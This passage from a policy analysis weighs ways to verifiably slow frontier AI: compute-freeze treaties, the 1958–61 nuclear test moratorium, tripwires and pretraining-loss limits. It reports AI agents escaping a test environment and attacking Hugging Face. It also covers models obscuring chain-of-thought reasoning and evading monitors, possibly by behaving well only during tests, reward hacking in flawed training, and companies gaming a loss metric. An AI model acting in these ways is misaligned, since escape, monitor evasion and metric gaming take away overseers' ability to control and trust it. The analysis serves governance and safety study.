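| Other training runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

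These ceilings are far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the compute limit for new models, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute and leave a wide margin.

That margin shrinks as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a hundredfold margin would last about four years.

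For this reason, the draft restricts research as well as training. The coalition would ban or closely monitor work on better general training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the training limits hard to break. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, the chips would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. But they could do 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could use them to break the limit on further training of an existing model, if the model fit in the chips' memory, without owning a cluster that the treaty covers.

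For monitored runs, developers would submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. This is a strong check, though it would also let either government hold up the other's harmless projects.

### The first 120 days

Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find its covered clusters, move them to declared sites and hand over a register. Its own authorities would do most of the searching, using compulsory reports and chip sales records, while foreign inspectors observed. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. They accept that a threshold of 16 chips will be hard to enforce.

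The draft's most useful rule for this period applies when the technical body decides that inspectors can't be confident about how a site uses its chips. The owner must then power the chips down, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. The shutdown could last a while, because Scher and colleagues think good security features for chips are still two to five years away.

The ban on large training runs has no grace period, so it would apply for up to four months without a complete list of chips. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 100,000 chips could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run.

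Scher and colleagues mention a quicker schedule for the biggest sites. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. This might give states more chances to hide small clusters, but it still seems the better choice, because small clusters will take longest to find on any schedule and the big sites could do the most forbidden training in the meantime.

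The draft also comes with a slower, hypothetical route to the same treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and research on verification. They would then set up secure channels between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of this second stage.

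The two countries would not negotiate the ceilings and test the checks until the third stage, and the treaty would not take effect until the fourth. That order is more realistic politically, but because the limits would come last, it gives up the main advantage of signing early.

### What the freeze would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. Companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. They think a freeze of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short to make superintelligence safe.

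They want people to be able to keep using existing AI. But if inspectors couldn't distinguish ordinary use from forbidden training, the rule on unverifiable chips could shut down those services too. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, idling all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $970 million a day. Slowing the connections between groups of chips, as described earlier, could avoid some of that cost.

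One of the draft's assumptions has weakened since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models existing in August of that year didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by being used. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI help. A freeze on training would leave such models running, and they could keep looking for better methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty signed once models are that capable would also have to control how people use them, which takes more invasive monitoring.

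The draft also depends on political will that didn't exist when they wrote it. They judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade them.

American voters may be more willing than their government to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. But accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centers would be a much bigger step than wanting slower progress. The Center for American Progress warned before the September talks that key groups might not engage with pacing until Washington or Beijing treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

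### Stopping in second place

A freeze could also lock in the current ranking. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to push China toward a mutual deal. Chips are an obvious source of leverage because AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much computing power as China.

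The threat of tighter controls would make the alternative to a deal less attractive. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 30 percent chance of overtaking the United States in an open race. It would give up that chance by accepting a freeze. If tighter controls would cut the chance to 10 percent, Beijing would have less to lose by agreeing.

Washington would have to be willing both to carry out the threat and to drop it after a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as undecided between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Once Washington sells China large numbers of chips, it can't take them back. AI Frontiers calculates that rules released in January could allow sales of as many as 2 million Nvidia H200 chips. But if Washington tightens controls whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by agreeing to a freeze.

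Pressure could also confirm Beijing's suspicions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

The equal ceilings in Scher and colleagues' draft would still leave the United States ahead, because companies could keep using the models they already have, and the best of those are American. Letting China catch up before the freeze began would answer its objection to that lead. But in Gan's model, cheating becomes worthwhile sooner when rivals are closely matched, so the freeze might be harder to maintain even if it were easier to agree on.

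### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has already tried a freeze by itself. On September 25, it suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models and gave no date for resuming, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment the weekend before. OpenAI had improved that environment's security after an earlier attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the upgrades were not enough. In August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some training that summer.

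Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on November 30, that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to the same standards. Their example was the September pause, when OpenAI stopped to catch up on safety and security work, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A Chinese translation of the passage appears in 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

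Outsiders could confirm little. They could see OpenAI's announcement and, four days later, its release of a new model that Le Recul says was rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The release didn't necessarily break the pause, since OpenAI may have finished the model beforehand. Power readings wouldn't have shown whether the pause was holding, because OpenAI was still serving customers. The embedded assessors it named in November had not yet started. Rival companies therefore had to take OpenAI's word for what it had stopped and for how long.

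Anthropic also announced a delay on the day of OpenAI's essay. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A run that hasn't started is even harder to check from outside than one that has stopped. Still, both companies accepted delays of weeks, though not years, without any assurance that their rivals would do the same.

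### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

Governments have also tried a freeze before agreeing on how to verify it. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land, together with ships and inspections, could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons. By early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. Nobody had built the monitoring posts, so each side relied on its own seismographs, air samples and spies.

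Further research made a nuclear test ban treaty harder to reach. Data from American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. American physicists then worked out that a cheater could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Research on AI verification could also show that violations are harder to detect or easier to hide than expected, so governments shouldn't assume that time alone will close the gap between AI capabilities and verification tools.

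The moratorium nevertheless lasted almost three years. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it didn't resume testing. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. It carried out roughly 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series that size takes months to prepare, and the Soviet Union had prepared it while negotiations continued.

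President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. But in June 1963 he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, so the promise needed no inspectors. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect.

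The nuclear testing moratorium shows that rivals can hold back for years without an agreed system of checks, but a secret AI training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion because it produces nothing like fallout. The closest AI equivalent to an atmospheric test may be restarting a large data center that inspectors have shut down and still monitor. An early freeze should probably focus on those sites.

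### Deciding how the limit ends

The test moratorium had no agreed conditions for ending, which is common even in formal treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties on weapons and the environment and finds none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their terms on ending mostly cover how a country can leave early.

Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years. During that time, a new international body would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the member states couldn't agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire.

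Finke's proposal is based on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which measures to take. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would make the limit binding from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting it to be decided later.

There are good reasons not to set conditions at signing for lifting the limit. If a council of experts made the decision, it might weigh the dangers differently from the governments, which could then feel they had lost control. A rule that lifts the limit after a period without AI incidents would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. It is also unclear how much a period without incidents under the limit would reveal about the dangers of lifting it.

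Under Finke's proposal, however, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and extension, then wait for the limit to lapse. Five years would also be barely enough time to develop verification hardware at the slow end of the rough schedule, even if engineers started when the agreement was signed.

Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

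Four months' notice protects members from outsiders much better than from each other. A state that had prepared secretly, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, could be training a frontier model soon after its notice expired. Leaving would take much longer under Scher and colleagues' draft. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that a departing country would spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large clusters, and that others could still act against it later if it raced for superintelligence.

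### The jump at the end of a freeze

Chips and ideas can pile up during a freeze, and developers could use them all at once when it ends. Suppose the stock of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r*. After *T* years, the effective computing power available for a training run has grown by

$$(g \times r)^T$$

The table uses the recent growth in world computing capacity, 2.6-fold a year.

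| Length of freeze | More chips, no better methods | Methods also improve 3-fold a year | Methods also improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 times | 8 times | 26 times |
| 2 years | 7 times | 61 times | 680 times |
| 5 years | 119 times | about 29,000 times | about 12 million times |

The five-year figures are too speculative to plan with, but even a two-year freeze could end in a large jump.

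The same growth would have happened without a freeze, however, and the dangerous models would have arrived sooner. A freeze does make the change more sudden, because developers would go straight from old models to much stronger ones, without intermediate models on which to practice their safety methods. The table probably exaggerates this jump, because companies that can't train bigger models have less reason to buy chips, and their engineers can't test ideas in large runs.

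A known end date could add to the problem. Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse could prepare for a burst of work when it does. Companies would also know when to lobby governments against renewing the limit.

Governments could make the jump smaller by limiting the number of new chips. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition cap yearly production so that members could replace old chips without building a stockpile. Governments could also raise the ceiling gradually, as Finke envisions. If they tripled it every three months, clearing a 680-fold backlog would take about a year and a half. But developers could use better methods in the first permitted run, so the first increase would have to be small, or the new ceiling might even have to start below the old one.

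### Research in secret

Better methods would be the hardest part of the backlog for governments to control. During the nuclear test moratorium, Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly ran very small experiments with nuclear material and considered them too weak to count as tests. AI researchers would have similar room to interpret the rules, because an experiment on a small model can be useful for a large one.

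Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do frontier research. Governments could also pay them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

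Some researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes forbidding citizens and companies of member states from assisting banned research anywhere, and researchers who did such work abroad would face arrest. It also recommends denying chips to countries that stay out. These measures would work better against companies and individuals than against a member government that ran the research itself.

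As AI takes over more of the research, a secret government program would also need fewer researchers. MIRI warns that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other states that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race.

A shorter freeze gives chips and secret ideas less time to accumulate. But a freeze of one or two years would probably end before the verification hardware was ready, so governments would have to decide whether to renew the freeze with the checks only partly built.

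## Tripwires and agreed capability limits

A freeze imposes losses from the first day, even if the models that governments fear are still years away. Under a tripwire, companies have to pause or slow down only once an agreed warning sign appears. Governments may find this easier to agree to, because nobody gives anything up at the start and each side can hope the warning sign is a long way off. But the people who see it first will usually work for the company that would have to pause or slow down.

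### Four tests of a tripwire

A tripwire between rivals works only if the other side can see the warning sign that triggers it, or at least check a report of it. The sign must appear early enough to leave time to act, and it must be hard for a company that wants to continue to hide or delay it. The parties also have to agree on the response in advance, because whoever is ahead when the sign appears will want to renegotiate it.

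The timing test is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the parties measure capability on an index that rises by *v* points a year, and set the trigger some way below the level they fear. They need

$$\frac{\text{danger level} - \text{trigger level}}{v} > \text{time to measure} + \text{time to respond}$$

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 16.6 points a year on its Capabilities Index (cited in Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). At that rate, a trigger set five points below the danger level gives about 110 days' warning. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report 113 days after the date it assessed, so a review at that speed would use up the whole warning period before anyone began to respond.

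Capability also rises in steps, one model at a time. GPT-6 Astra scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index. If testers see only finished models, the first model to reach the trigger could already be close to or past the danger level.

### Warning signs for two governments

Wagman wants the United States and China to agree on a list of warning signs that should make both slow down. An AI agent copying itself onto outside servers would be an unmistakable sign, and the servers' owners might report it. But it would come late, because people would already have lost control of the agent.

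Earlier signs are often hidden from outsiders. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The state also says that hundreds of agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. Hugging Face could report that attack, but a loss of control inside a company's test environment has no outside victim to report it. A rival government that relied on visible incidents would miss most of what the lawsuit alleges.

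An instruction to brake would also leave the two governments to decide which work stops and for how long. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests the more specific response of redirecting resources away from risky automated research once AI passes a threshold. That would cost companies less than a shutdown because they could keep using their chips for other work. But it would be harder to check, because the same chips can switch from a risky experiment to a safety experiment within a day.

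In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the work that a pacing rule should restrict. They want it to slow progress even when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and they want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety, but they would rather restrict a harmless project than miss one that advances capabilities. If experts found the exemptions for narrow safety work or product development too hard to judge, the rule could omit them.

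Even with a clear definition, verifying an agreement between rival states would require inspectors to read job records, the kind of access governments are most reluctant to give.

The threshold would be hard to measure too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of three possible measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders would learn a lot if every lab published these. But an agreement might require a response once AI had doubled the speed of progress. METR's estimate of that speedup at Anthropic was about double, with a wide margin of error, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

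### Amodei's speed limit

In two essays on pacing the frontier, from September and November 2026, Dario Amodei argues for slower capability gains, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and global coordination. More than 1,300 lab employees had already signed a letter supporting pacing that July.

The speed limit is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If a new generation of models would otherwise take *D* days, and the wait adds its full length to each generation, the pace falls to this share of what it was:

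$$\frac{D}{D + 14}$$

With a new generation of models every 90 days, the 14-day wait would reduce the pace of development to 87 percent of its normal rate. If AI researchers shortened the cycle to 14 days, the wait would halve the pace, and with a two-day cycle it would cut the pace to an eighth. If each model helped build the next, there could be at most about 26 generations a year. The rule would therefore slow development only a little now but much more if recursive self-improvement takes off, which seems desirable. The actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

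Amodei's rule has a simple trigger, the end of training, and a fixed response. But training has no clear end, so a company could describe a model as unfinished for months while its engineers used early versions. Outsiders could tell only if embedded evaluators were watching how staff used the model. Two weeks is also a short time for safety tests, though it would give those evaluators a chance to examine a model before it helped to build its successor.

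### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the most detailed tripwire of 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, reports OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and suggests that rival labs base shared limits on this measure.

During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next. For a test text of *N* tokens,

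$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared in position *i*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between those points, assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks the pretraining advances needed to reach that loss are conceivable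 as soon as 2027.

He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

In September, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why monitoring models' written reasoning needs a successor. He describes OpenAI's ability to rely on it as steadily diminishing. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and because developers have to supervise those messages, the models may learn to tidy up their reasoning too. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no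 reasoning down. Pretraining loss is therefore a sensible trigger for a limit that depends on monitoring, because the improvements that lower it also leave less written reasoning to monitor.

Developers can also track loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit rather than learn of the breach by testing the finished model. Unlike a fixed compute limit, a loss limit remains effective when training methods improve, because a model with a loss of 0.70 counts the same even if it was trained with a tenth of the compute.

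*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold at that level would not have covered them.

### Progress that loss doesn't show

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

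Most obviously, pretraining loss does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss also failed to track scores at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, a weakness that ordinary capability tests share.

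OpenAI's history also casts doubt on whether the sign would come early enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period, and nobody watching only the loss would have noticed. The loss then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain this pattern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the pattern is a measurement artifact but doesn't rule it out.

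Kaplan also expects that companies held back in pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. A model that earns rewards in a badly designed training exercise can learn to pursue the wrong thing. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

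These are good objections to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the problems, and he also asked for limits based on "other measurements." He didn't specify which, and a limit on reinforcement learning would be much harder to write than a numerical limit on loss.

### Making a good model look worse

Companies normally want their models to score well, but a company close to a loss limit would want a worse score. Kaplan thinks it could get one with almost no downside by changing how it trains the model.

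Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example in Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that at once. A subtler company could make one token in every hundred about 1,100 times less likely than the model would otherwise judge it. The average loss would rise by

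$$\frac{\ln 1{,}100}{100} \approx 0.07$$

That is enough to make a model with a loss of 0.69 appear to have a loss of 0.76, even though it predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before.

Auditors could read the training code and data to look for such tricks. They could also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability comes back. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch the worst cases, but they are less sure that anyone could define cheating precisely. For example, a company might have an honest reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and that could change its score on ordinary next-token prediction.

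Even honest companies can't yet compare their models' loss per token directly. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, posted the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 150, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model, although the two are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and several OpenAI researchers replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard.

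The labs also use different test texts, because each measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, because a company that had the text could train its model to do badly on just those passages. But to run the test, either the company must give its model to the tester or the tester must give the text to the company. To avoid this, the United States and China would again need a computer that both trust, and they don't have one.

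Chinese models would often be easier to check than American ones. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with the pretrained version's weights can measure its loss. Ivanov did this for 19 open-weight models from his own machine. A Chinese verifier couldn't do the same for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and neither side could do it for the other's unreleased models.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

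Ivanov used those 19 models to estimate how much a loss limit would achieve. They were reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He adjusted their losses for how they split text, then fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its loss after pretraining. This separates the gains due to better pretraining from other gains.

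At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the fixed-loss gains were 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. If it carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

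Halving the speed of progress could still help a lot. In an earlier example, a dangerous capability was 14 months away and verification hardware was, on the most optimistic estimate, two years away. If progress continued at 52 percent of its old speed, the best end of Ivanov's interval, the capability would take 27 months to arrive, three months longer than the hardware. At 75 percent, the worst end, the capability would arrive after about 19 months, before the hardware was ready.

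Ivanov isn't sure that the trend would hold for closed models, especially if a limit made later training and longer reasoning the only ways to improve them. Companies would then have a strong reason to improve both. Larsen and colleagues think it's plausible that pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter systems despite the limit.

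They also worry that better pretraining methods would pile up unused, as they could during a freeze. A thief could pass them to a company or country outside the agreement, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Its jump in capabilities would be smaller than after a full freeze because other kinds of training would have continued. Larsen and colleagues would restrict pretraining research too, but they support a loss limit even without that restriction, because the delay is useful and the parties might raise the limit only gradually.

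Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models. He objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. This is a problem for Pachocki's milestone, because if labs can't agree on what counts as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the limit could last indefinitely, or end when one lab announces that its new monitor is good enough.

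### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would publish loss figures but add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index; a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants auditors inside the labs to check the results, because outsiders have no access to some of the models.

Each addition makes up for a weakness of loss but also has its own weakness. A score taken after training would have caught o3, but only after OpenAI had built it. The monitoring test measures the danger directly, though a model that can evade a monitor might also recognize the test and behave well during it. Figures for the speed-up of AI research are still very uncertain.

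An agreement could require a response when any one of several warning signs appeared. If each of three signs had a 60 percent chance of giving timely warning, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be about 94 percent. But if each sign also had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the parties would face a 27 percent annual chance of at least one unnecessary pause. Using several signs would also help less against a company that set out to deceive, since a company that hid one measurement would probably hide all three.

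### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has already reported reaching a tripwire it set for itself. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended S-1 filing for prospective investors, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

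Counting expected progress is a good design, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. Publishing the result in a securities filing also gives a company some reason to report bad news early, because investors can sue over misleading filings.

Amodei announced 20 days later that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other projects, including alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

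These are real sacrifices, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged that it had been met, chose the length of the delay, and will decide when the delay ends. A rival had no standard for judging whether six weeks was a serious response.

METR had published its own assessment five days before the filing, so an outsider had looked at much of the same evidence. But METR could not declare a threshold met or order a pause. Because of the redactions, a foreign government reading the two documents would have learned little beyond what it could already have guessed, that progress was probably fast.

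### Companies that set their own pace

The Rupture Brief objects that the labs are drafting the limits on AI themselves, each with a score that it measures on its own private code. Neither Pachocki's November essay nor Altman and Brockman's November 30 essay names an outside verifier. A company that sets its own limit can choose one that it won't reach for a year, or one that a competitor will reach first. As long as the labs' scores aren't comparable, outsiders can't tell which company is closest to the limit.

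Pachocki doesn't seem to want this to be permanent. In September he called for mandatory safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues support the loss limit, provided a reasonable third party acts as judge. Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the measure.

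There is a case for letting companies develop the measurements first. They have the data, and Pachocki could publish a loss curve within weeks when a government might have spent a year negotiating to see one. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after Pachocki's essay, so rivals can prompt each other to be more open without a treaty. But companies are poorly placed to decide whether they themselves have exceeded an agreed limit, so an agreement could use their measurements and give that decision to somebody else.

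### The gap moves to the sign

Tripwires still leave a verification gap. Before the agreed warning sign appears, each side has to trust that the other would notice and report it. Afterward, each has to check that the other is pausing. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance each that somebody measures the sign correctly, that the other side learns of it in time, and that both carry out the response. All three would happen only about half the time.

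Watching for a sign, however, is a smaller task than enforcing a limit on training, which requires a verifier to account for how a country's chips are used. Evaluators could concentrate on the best models at perhaps a dozen companies, and some already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluators could start with loss and post-training scores while engineers built better tools, provided that the companies could neither remove the evaluators nor stop them from reporting that a model had reached the trigger.

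Compliance could be easier to verify if crossing a tripwire required companies to switch off particular data centers, because inspectors could confirm this with the tools they already have. To verify that companies had stopped risky research, inspectors would have to understand everything the chips were doing. The parties could list the data centers when they signed the agreement, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate the list after a tripwire was crossed.

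This partly answers the fourth premise. It could work for companies that both governments know about, if each government accepts outside evaluators before it has reason to fear their findings. A secret project would have no evaluators to measure its loss, so a state running one could continue after the known companies on both sides had stopped.
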